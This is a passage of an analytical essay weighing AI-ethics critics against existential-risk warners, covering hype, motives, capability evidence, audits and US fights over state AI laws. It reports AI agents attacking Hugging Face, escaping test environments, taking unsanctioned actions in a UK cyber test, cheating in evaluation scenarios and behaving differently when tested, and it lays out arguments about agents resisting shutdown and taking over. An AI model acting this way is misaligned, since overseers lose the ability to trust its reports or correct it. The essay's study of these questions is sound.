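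Bender finds the same habit in everyday language. She told KQED that a sentence such as "AI needs lots of data" hides the people who are collecting the data to build something. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, says chief executives talk about the danger as if they were "somehow passive witnesses" to it. Gebru says chatbots encourage the mistake because companies design them to suggest "some sort of superhuman brain" behind the text (quoted in Democracy Now!, *2026 Right Livelihood Awards Announced in Stockholm*, 2026).

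Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, turn this argument into a sociological theory. In a classic moral panic, newspapers and politicians exaggerate the threat from a marginal group, which takes the blame for problems with deeper causes. Luccioni and LaCroix call the panic about AI an inversion of this pattern because industry leaders promote it and the villain is an imaginary, all-capable version of their own software. They warn protesters that treating "AI" as a single creature with intentions strengthens the companies' story. But calling the fear a panic assumes that it exceeds the danger, which people who warn of extinction dispute.

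Describing a system as an agent does not have to excuse its maker. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI was still responsible for containing them. The law has long dealt with things that act on their own. If a tiger escapes from a private zoo, the owner usually has to pay for the damage even if the fence was good, because tigers act independently. The blame shifts only if judges, reporters and the public accept autonomy as an excuse, and an advocate of strict liability could cite the companies' own descriptions of their systems as a reason to hold them liable.

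### Building first

In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, a November 2026 podcast published by Duran (2026), Gebru described another way the warnings serve AI companies. She hears in them a "coded message" that AI will bring utopia if "the good guys, the vanguards of humanity" control it, and an apocalypse if anyone else does. Such a warning becomes a reason to give the company that issues it money, electricity and government contracts.

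Critics apply the same reasoning to rivalry between countries. *The AGI Mythology* says that existential-risk arguments feed an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous systems from China, and it connects these arguments to increasingly aggressive export controls. It also describes the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent $1 billion, partly out of anxiety about Japan, and which failed to meet its own goals. Literary Hub's *On the Very Real Dangers of the Artificial Intelligence Hype Machine* traces the tactic back further, to Cold War researchers who won defence money by stressing the contest with the Soviets. These precedents show that having a rival helps with fundraising, but not that any given rival is imaginary.

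The two sides disagree about whether a careful company lowers the risk of catastrophe by competing to build advanced AI first. Suppose the risk is 5% if a careful company builds it first and 20% if a careless one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 12.5%, the average of the two. But competition may make both companies hurry. If that raises their risks to 10% and 30%, the average is 20% again, and the careful company has gained a valuable business without reducing the risk. The case for building first depends on the careful company replacing a careless one without speeding everyone up. According to the AI Now Institute's chapter, those most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along, which suggests that this condition was not met.

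Responding to an essay of 12 September 2026 in which Amodei called for slower AI development, Barrett says that Amodei should slow his own company and "just do it". Barrett also asks for stricter testing standards that would stop experimental models from getting into other people's servers. The obvious objection to a unilateral halt is that a careless rival would then win, but a company that tested its models more strictly would give its rivals little advantage.

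### Keeping models closed

A company can sell access to a model that stays on its own computers, or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so if a model might help to cause a catastrophe, that is a reason to forbid publication. A ban would also remove the free models that compete with paid ones, and critics usually cite this effect when they allege regulatory capture. Alexander summarises their suspicion as the idea that an unsafe product "can only be trusted to a few big politically-connected companies".

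AI companies benefit from restrictions on free models only if those models would otherwise take enough of their paying customers to matter. The safety argument is a pretext only if there is also some other adequate protection against a dangerous model that anyone can download. People who fear extinction doubt that there is, so this dispute depends on how dangerous the models are.

In 2023, Bender and Hanna objected that nobody could check OpenAI's claim that its language model GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data, because the company would not disclose or even describe the data. Fear of catastrophe may justify keeping a model's weights secret, but it is a poor reason to keep an independent auditor from inspecting the training data in confidence. An auditor looking for discrimination might need that access.

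### Junk and menace

Several of the critics call AI systems unreliable and also object that companies profit from making them seem dangerous. These charges are in tension. Customers will find out if the systems work badly, and the warnings should then stop working as advertising. But if the systems are as capable as the warnings imply, the warnings may be true, and it is odd to call them a distraction.

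The harsher descriptions of language models also fit current models poorly. Bender and Hanna wrote in 2023 that language models could not reason and resembled "enormous Magic 8 Balls". *The AGI Mythology* cites an early-2025 survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Models have since improved a great deal. Ringer, a severe critic of the AI companies, described them in September 2026 as rushing out results on large open problems in mathematics, and an AI model has broken into Hugging Face.

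The critics' best answer is that a company can profit when people believe its product is powerful, whether or not it is, and that a system can do harm without being competent. A police officer who thinks face-recognition software is nearly infallible will arrest the person it picks out. If the match is wrong, an innocent person is jailed because the software made an error and the officer trusted it. People hand over more decisions to AI when it seems more impressive, so hype helps cause discrimination as well as distracting from it. The answer also holds for highly capable systems, because no tool can confirm that a model has judged a tenant fairly in the way a proof checker can confirm that it has solved a mathematical problem.

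It doesn't make the extinction warnings false, however, because a system that is unreliable at one task can still be dangerously capable at another, as the Hugging Face incident suggests. Barrett's version of the case is stronger because it doesn't depend on the product being bad. He accepts that the executives may be warning about a real danger and asks why they don't act on it.

Critics' accounts of the companies' financial motives are also in tension. One account is that the warnings are advertising, meant to attract investment through fear. Wimbish and Dayen suggest that the real reason for the calls to slow down could be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI are spending money. This is possible, because each company spends partly to keep up with the others, and an agreement to slow down would let all of them save. In the podcast, Gebru first says that the companies were amplifying their warnings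 as their stock-market listings approached, then says that they were using the warnings as an excuse not to list.

If speeding up, slowing down, listing and not listing all count as proof of self-interest, none of them is strong evidence of it. A fair test would be an action, named in advance, that a self-interested company would refuse to take. Critics have proposed such tests. Joy Buolamwini's was whether companies that fear their products would stop releasing them, and Barrett's is whether Amodei will slow Anthropic down without waiting for a treaty.

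### Sincere warnings can still be useful

None of the six routes requires anyone to lie. Calo counted signatories of the 2023 extinction statement among his mentors and friends and thought most of them were genuinely worried, but he still expected the public's fixation on extinction to benefit the industry. Bristow and colleagues report the same argument about academics and charities, that they may promote corporate interests without meaning to. A company can hire, quote or invite to a conference the people whose sincere warnings happen to suit it, and ignore the others.

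Alexander points out that Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. He also lists people who gave up money to speak, including Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that companies made up the fear to sell products, but much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic gains from the fear now.

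Some critics allege that the people issuing the warnings are acting in bad faith, or at least have a cosy relationship with AI companies, but those people's biographies count against the charge. *AI 2027* is a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction. Hanna told KQED that its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked at OpenAI. In fact he had left in 2024, and Alexander reports that he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

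### The TESCREAL argument

If many of the people who build AI sincerely fear it, their fear needs an explanation other than profit. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offered one in a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday. They coined the word TESCREAL from the initials of seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which hopes to transform human beings through technology
- extropianism, an early and mostly libertarian form of transhumanism
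- singularitarianism, the expectation that self-improving machines will abruptly remake the world
- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligence spreading through the universe and redesigning it
- rationalism, here an online community devoted to better reasoning that took up AI risk early
- effective altruism
- longtermism

Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed Torres, who had spent ten years in these circles and worked on AI safety there. Torres said that profit fully explains most companies but is at most half of the explanation for AI companies. According to Torres, Google, Microsoft and Amazon invested for the money, but the founders of DeepMind started the company because they already believed superintelligence would bring either utopia or, by default, destruction. Torres said much the same of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the field of AI safety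 grew out of the same movement. On this account, the people building superintelligence and the people warning about it both believe it is the most important event in history, but they disagree about how to survive it.

The connection to eugenics is mainly through transhumanism. Julian Huxley, the British biologist who popularised that word in 1957, was president of the British Eugenics Society a few years later. Gebru and Torres see the ambition to engineer better people, or to create superior beings that succeed them, as a continuation of the older ambition to breed better people. They also think the ideology distorts priorities. Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, and him replying that climate change would not kill every human but AI could. In a passage quoted by Eye magazine, Bender and Hanna say they would expect people worried about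 humanity's future to be working as hard as possible for decarbonisation, but instead they see a "mad dash" towards models that use more energy.

Bristow and colleagues report two objections, that the acronym TESCREAL lumps together people who disagree and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people urging it believe. They also note that Gebru and Torres acknowledge they are unsure how many AI developers hold these views. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who give the warnings much of their scientific credibility, became known for neural-network research, not through any of the seven movements.

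Pirate Wires' *Robots are Racist*, a hostile and mocking reply, fairly points out that hopes and fears about machines with general intelligence have been part of AI from the beginning. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), which rejects the existential-risk thesis, traces the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965, decades before effective altruism. This history weakens Torres's claim that AGI would almost certainly not be a topic today without these ideologies. It does less to undermine the narrower claim that believers founded the leading companies, because they could still have raised the money to pursue an older idea.

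A belief's origins don't settle whether it is true. Karl Pearson was a committed eugenicist, but investigators now use his chi-squared test to check hiring data for racial discrimination. Bad origins can still give people a reason to look for inherited assumptions, such as that intelligence is a single quantity and that more of it makes a being more valuable. Someone could drop both assumptions and still worry about a capable system that pursues the wrong goal.

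The remedy that follows from the paper doesn't depend on the genealogy. Jenna Burrell, who co-edited the journal issue, takes the paper to support a return to ordinary engineering, where people build a tool for one job, such as diagnosing a disease, and can therefore understand and control what it does. An auditor could test such a tool for bias, and someone who fears uncontrollable AI would have much less reason to fear it.

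## The case made by those who warn of existential risk

The leading companies build and sell general systems that can work through long tasks with little supervision, rather than the single-purpose tools that Burrell recommends. People who warn of extinction mostly have such general systems in mind. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), most of them academic philosophers, set out the usual argument in five steps in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Risto Uuk, however, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this danger.

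Those who warn of existential risk argue first that an AI agent could meet its target in a way nobody wanted, because people leave most of what they want unsaid. An agent told to cut a hospital's average wait for surgery, for example, could strike the most complicated patients off the list. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. The second part of the argument is that an agent can reach almost any target more easily with more money, computing power and access, and cannot reach it after being switched off. An agent that plans well therefore has reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if nobody gave it those aims.

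Third, AI systems that can do AI research may speed up their own improvement, leaving people less time to catch mistakes. Fourth, when the surgeons notice the missing patients and try to correct the agent, it has reason to resist because the correction would keep it from reaching its target. Finally, if the agent can plan, hack and persuade better than the staff can, it will probably succeed.

If the agent is weak, the scenario ends when an administrator restores the list. The full conclusion requires all five steps, so modest doubts about each one compound. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 33%, while someone who gives each step 50% arrives at 3%. Two people can therefore differ tenfold in their estimates of the danger without disagreeing sharply about any one step.

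Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told El País in 2024 that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Geoffrey Hinton disagrees. In *'Sock puppets'*, Field (2026) reports him telling an audience in Toronto that "being intelligent and wanting what we want [are] two very different things". The hospital's agent might understand that the surgeons would object, but if its training rewarded only the waiting-time figure, it could still have learned to cancel operations.

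### Weak controls and hurried companies

Developers shape a model's behavior partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they rate highly more likely. Hinton objects that this produces answers people like but doesn't guarantee that the system is pursuing the intended goals.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that the method works because judging an answer is usually easier than writing one. That advantage disappears when the work is too long or difficult for the rater to judge. Researchers have proposed remedies such as debate, in which one system defends its answer against challenges from another, often a copy of itself, and a person decides who won. Debate helps only if the challenger can expose a flaw more easily than the defender can hide it.

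Testing has limits too. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who helped invent learning from human feedback, as saying that AI systems can notice a test and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

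Competition discourages care because a company that delays a model for safety bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit. Suppose five companies each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe this year, so the chance that at least one of them does is 9.6%. If one company removes its own risk entirely, the total falls only to 7.8%. Christiano told Patel that poor security adds to the disadvantage of slowing down, because if a company held back a powerful model, somebody might steal it, or the techniques for building it, and continue the work.

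### A worry older than the companies

Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote in the journal *Science* that anyone who uses a machine they can't effectively interfere with had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good wrote in his 1965 essay on the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

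None of the three had an AI company to promote. Wiener also worried about immediate harm, and in 1949 he warned the president of the American car workers' union in a letter that automation would cost people their jobs. But the early warnings were unreliable about timing. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

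Hinton left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He gave up a senior job, though he still gains attention from the subject and now hosts an annual lecture series on it. Swoboda and colleagues note that many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, including academics and politicians, don't share the interests that executives may have in such warnings.

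Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which depends on donors who take the danger seriously. That gives him an interest in being believed, but his demands would be expensive for AI companies. His September 2026 *Statement* for the institute (Aguirre, 2026) called for licensing, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

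### What a motive can and cannot show

A roofer who says that a roof leaks will earn money if the owner believes him, but his interest doesn't make the roof dry.

It does affect how much his word is worth as evidence, and a simple formula shows by how much:

odds after hearing the claim = odds before × (chance of saying it if true ÷ chance of saying it if false)

Suppose a listener gives some danger a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9. A disinterested expert would warn of it 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, so her warning multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, and raises the probability to 31%. Now suppose an executive profits so much from the warning that he would give it 90% of the time either way. His warning is worthless as evidence, so the probability stays at 10%. It doesn't fall below 10%, because a motive to exaggerate is not evidence of safety.

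A warning should be discounted heavily when the speaker would give it whether or not it were true and nobody can check it. The discount should be smaller when the speaker gives something up by speaking, as Hinton did. Ten executives whose companies profit from the same warning count for much less than ten independent witnesses. These rules apply to reassurance as well. Swoboda and colleagues list Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, among the sceptics who wanted attention kept on current problems. Meta was then developing advanced models and stood to lose from strict rules on them, so his doubts should be discounted too.

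A published result that has been confirmed by an outside check doesn't depend on the publisher's honesty, so it is as good from a source with a stake in the matter as from anyone else. A company can still choose which results to publish, so a run of successes may be weak evidence of how often its systems fail.

### Overrated and unreliable

People who claim that warnings of danger advertise AI usually also assume that the products are unreliable and overrated. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, as the warnings spread. Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that the warnings caused this rise and found none. They suggest that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the alarm.

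The evidence weighs against the premise where people can check a system's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. That length was about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that the length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

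That measure is also uncertain. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that a jump from three minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times barely changed the doubling time. The task lengths were less certain, and a systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

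A bigger problem is that such tasks may not closely resemble ordinary work. The technology writer Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's measure with data from inside two AI companies in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. By the formula above, the companies' figures deserve more trust than most company statements, because a company that wanted only to make its products sound all-powerful would have little reason to publish them.

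AI models are also weak at judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. But within a year, newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence of ability, because a proof checker examines every step and no one has to take the result on trust. OpenAI's October 2026 post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* presented its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus, which had been open since 1991. A day after the models found the proof, it had been translated into the proof-checking language Lean. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next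 year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

The same systems still guess when they do not know an answer. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, published in November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. Some systems also cheat. The security company Gray Swan ran AI agents through 25 scenarios for its December 2026 *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the share of runs in which they cheated ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, so a model that rarely cheats can still make up facts. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had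 solved, yet it sometimes misread nuanced instructions.

It is wrong to call AI overrated in mathematics and much of programming, though the claim remains arguable for work that depends on judgement. AI is still unreliable, which matters to a tenant whose application a model rejects based on a guess. But an agent that cheats scores well without doing what its developers wanted, which is the first step of the argument for existential risk, so the examples of cheating that critics collect are also some of the evidence for the warners' case.

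None of this shows that a system that can prove theorems could overpower a government. Nor does it refute the critics' complaint that companies gain when people trust a product more than it deserves.

### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the danger of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developers did not intend, was low as of July. One limitation it listed was that the models might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim of low risk for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards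 and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This is consistent with the critics' view that present systems are unlikely to seize control, but it offers little reassurance about later ones. The protection comes from the systems' limited ability, and METR's own measurements show that ability is rising fast. Unless safeguards improve at the same rate, each new model removes some of the protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a further METR estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. He reports that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase, which bears on the third step of the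 argument.

METR is not wholly independent of Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions to the review. It did redact most of the evidence that METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These are good reasons to give METR's assessments less weight, but METR has also contradicted Anthropic in public. In May METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

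Some evidence comes from government testing. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test that Britain's AI Security Institute conducted with the usual cyber safeguards switched off.

At the Toronto lectures in November 2026, where Hinton also spoke, Christiano opened by claiming that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world as humans do now, and that an individual could no more stop them than stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

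A constant risk of about 21% a year reaches 50% in three years. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly more if developers race ahead without precautions. Even 10% is ten times the figure in the present-lives calculation, although a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. METR's low estimate doesn't contradict him, because METR was assessing models that existed in July and he was forecasting models that companies may build next.

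His interests conflict. He runs the Alignment Research Center, whose work matters more if he is right. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, though he said he was speaking as a private citizen. Yet he wants AI developers to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks could take six to 12 months. That would be costly for OpenAI, and he admits that few people share his view. His warning is therefore more credible than an executive's sales pitch, but the 10% is still his own judgement. Readers can check the mathematical results he cites and still think his figure is far too high, because those results don't show that an AI system would try to take control.

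## The case for pursuing both concerns together

The case for pursuing both concerns together starts from a shared interest in outside inspection. A job applicant has her own reasons to want it for the software that rejected her, and someone who thinks Christiano's 10% estimate is far too high can still want it for OpenAI's models before release. Discrimination and catastrophe have some causes in common, so some of the same laws should reduce both.

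An employer usually can't see why a screening tool rejects a candidate, and a developer can't reliably tell a frontier model's goals from its weights. Companies rush to release both kinds of system because they fear losing customers to rivals. A few firms supply the underlying models, so one flaw can reach thousands of customers, and the people harmed seldom get compensation from the supplier. Bristow and colleagues list competitive pressure and limited accountability among the root causes that both camps want to address. They add that both camps seem to worry that flaws built in now will be harder to fix later.

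The proposed remedies are outside audits, incident reporting, liability and whistleblower protection. With incident reports, a regulator could notice that five employers had complained about the same vendor, or that agents at three laboratories had escaped their test environments. Whistleblower protection could cover both a researcher like Gebru, whose managers objected to a paper on bias, and one like Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over catastrophic risk.

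The shared causes explain only part of each problem. A patient, transparent company that faced strict liability could still train a hiring model on managers' biased decisions if nobody checked them for bias. A developer could also remove all bias from its data and still build an agent that resists being switched off.

### One audit, two systems

The hiring model from the earlier example passed 80 of 200 men and 48 of 200 equally qualified women, a gap of 16 percentage points. An outside auditor would first check whether chance could explain the gap. With groups this size, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so the gap is 3.4 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large in fewer than one in a thousand audits.

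Next the auditor looks for the cause. She resubmits the women's applications with one detail changed, such as the name of a women's college or a career break, and sees which changes raise the score. Burrows warns in the essays by Akinwumi and colleagues that vendors are unlikely to reveal many proprietary details, but the auditor can run this test just by submitting applications. If the career break lowers scores and is unrelated to job performance, the vendor can remove it and retrain the model on a better measure than the managers' old decisions. The auditor then repeats the count on real applicants, because next year's applicants may differ. New York City has required employers to commission yearly bias audits of such tools since 2023.

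The auditor would start testing a frontier model before its release. She would first test what it can do, such as whether it can break into a practice network, preferably with its safeguards switched off so that refusals don't hide its abilities. She would then test what it tends to do by giving it long tasks with opportunities to sabotage the work or evade monitoring. A model that misbehaves in 1% of runs would still pass 300 in a row about 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs only just rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million clean runs. These figures also assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, and Christiano says models already behave differently when they do.

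The two audits therefore need different laws. Bias shows up in ordinary use and depends on the employer's applicants and cut-off score as well as on the model, so the law has to apply to the employer. If an audit misses bias, a later one can find it and a court can award damages. A catastrophic failure might be rare and irreversible, so the law has to apply to the developer early and let the auditor stop a release. The auditor may also have to keep some findings secret, such as a method of attack, whereas rejected applicants need the bias results published.

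A law that requires "independent testing" without further detail could easily address one concern and neglect the other. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) describes a federal proposal that covers developers of powerful frontier models but leaves most companies that use AI outside its direct scope, so its auditors would have no reason to visit an employer that uses AI. Audits of developers and audits of employers can still share rules on auditors' independence, a right of access, and protection from retaliation. Bristow and colleagues cite an open letter asking for a safe harbour for independent AI evaluation as an example of work that brings the camps together.

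### Agreement without a shared theory

Scholars were trying to reconcile the camps well before the 2023 quarrel. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists." He wanted people to divide over whether to develop AI for its intellectual interest or for the benefit of society, rather than over near-term versus long-term AI.

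In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that people focused on near-term harms and people focused on long-term risks had practical reasons to pay attention to each other's work. Policies and collaborations on privacy or bias could affect how societies handle more powerful systems later, and people working on bias could use the forecasting and contingency planning of those focused on long-term risks. Loi and colleagues at AlgorithmWatch, though hostile to longtermism, say they are open to borrowing forecasting methods. The argument for paying attention to work on bias is harder for civil-rights advocates to welcome, because it rests partly on that work's usefulness as preparation for more powerful systems.

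In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the AI system is, how far into the future its effects extend, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. A simple hiring tool might have very long-lasting effects, and they ask whether injustices from current algorithms could make inequality irreversible. That question concerns both present technology and distant consequences, so sorting people into two camps hides it.

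Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe an argument that went wrong because of the labels "near-term" and "long-term". The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts didn't expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was near. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it already was to work on the danger. The labels have become less suitable since then, because AI agents that break out of their tests are already a problem.

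In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that the camps agree on policies without having to agree on the reasons for them. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law. It suits cases where a practical problem is urgent and people can't settle their disagreement soon. They give the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example of what such agreements have made possible. A bias campaigner and someone who fears extinction could both vote for an audit law without agreeing on whether superintelligence is possible. Stix and Maas suggest four areas for cooperation: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and tools that let authorities manipulate what citizens see and think.

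Some who favour pursuing both concerns together argue that scientists who agreed on concrete goals helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, while a public feud in the early 2000s reduced nanotechnology researchers' influence. A few chosen cases can't establish that unity was decisive, and the treaty had other causes.

They are more useful on the limits of such an agreement. It can break down without warning because nobody has worked out how far it extends. It can also cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Or the two sides may turn out to agree only on wording. The statement "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" commits nobody to anything, whereas a certification scheme with named safety tests creates specific obligations. The two audits above are a good reason to insist on naming the tests.

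### Catastrophe by accumulation

Stix and Maas note that present problems can leave a society more vulnerable to advanced AI later. Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that such problems can themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh calls this type "accumulative" because smaller harms gradually weaken institutions until some shock causes a collapse from which humanity can't recover, and distinguishes it from an abrupt, "decisive" catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

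Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made public argument nearly impossible, hackers use insecure household devices as weapons, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments use AI for surveillance and discriminatory profiling. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and distrusted governments can't coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

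Suppose, for illustration, that a shock this severe has a 2% chance of occurring each year. If a healthy society fails to recover from one such shock in 100, its risk of permanent collapse over 50 years is about 1%. If a weakened society fails to recover from one in five, its risk is about 18%, even though the shocks are no more frequent.

It is less clear how much of that increase comes from discrimination. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, a cyberattack starts a collapse that might have happened in much the same way without the profiling. To the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, she replies that the modern world is tightly connected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but societies recovered from it. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test the idea and leaves open where the critical thresholds lie.

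She proposes that separate bodies monitor the effects of AI in each sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do, alongside central oversight of advanced AI development. An employment regulator would then check hiring tools even if biased hiring never contributes to a collapse.

### AlgorithmWatch's objection

Loi and colleagues accept that accountability work and long-term safety research could in theory inform each other. They think this stops working once one side treats extinction as categorically more important, because then "one framework is designed to override the other." An ally who reasons this way will support bias audits when doing so requires no sacrifice, but abandon them for a chance to reduce extinction risk.

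Suppose Congress offers a deal that would require testing of frontier models and cancel every state law on biased hiring. Someone who multiplies a tiny reduction in extinction risk by 10¹⁷ future lives should accept it at once. An incompletely theorized agreement would not prevent this trade, since the partners never agreed on what either could trade away.

The objection applies to people who make that calculation, and many who fear extinction don't. Observers can see how allies behave when someone offers them a trade, and Congress has been working on trades of this kind since 2025.

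### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems for ten years. People called this a "moratorium", which is confusing because the bill would have paused regulation, while campaigners for a moratorium on police facial recognition want to pause the use of the technology.

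The block's wording covered both hiring tools and frontier models, which gave the two camps the same reason to oppose it. The Leadership Conference and the Future of Life Institute both fought it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Musicians had a stake because Tennessee had passed a law against AI imitations of their voices. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the block. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the block's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise failed. The alliance was also easy to form, because neither camp was being offered anything in return for accepting the block.

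Republicans were promoting similar language again by November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to sue over state AI laws and made states with laws deemed "onerous" ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, responded that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

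Colorado's 2024 act was the best-known state law written specifically against algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". So even without a federal statute, the advocates who had won 99 to 1 in the Senate lost much of what they had been defending.

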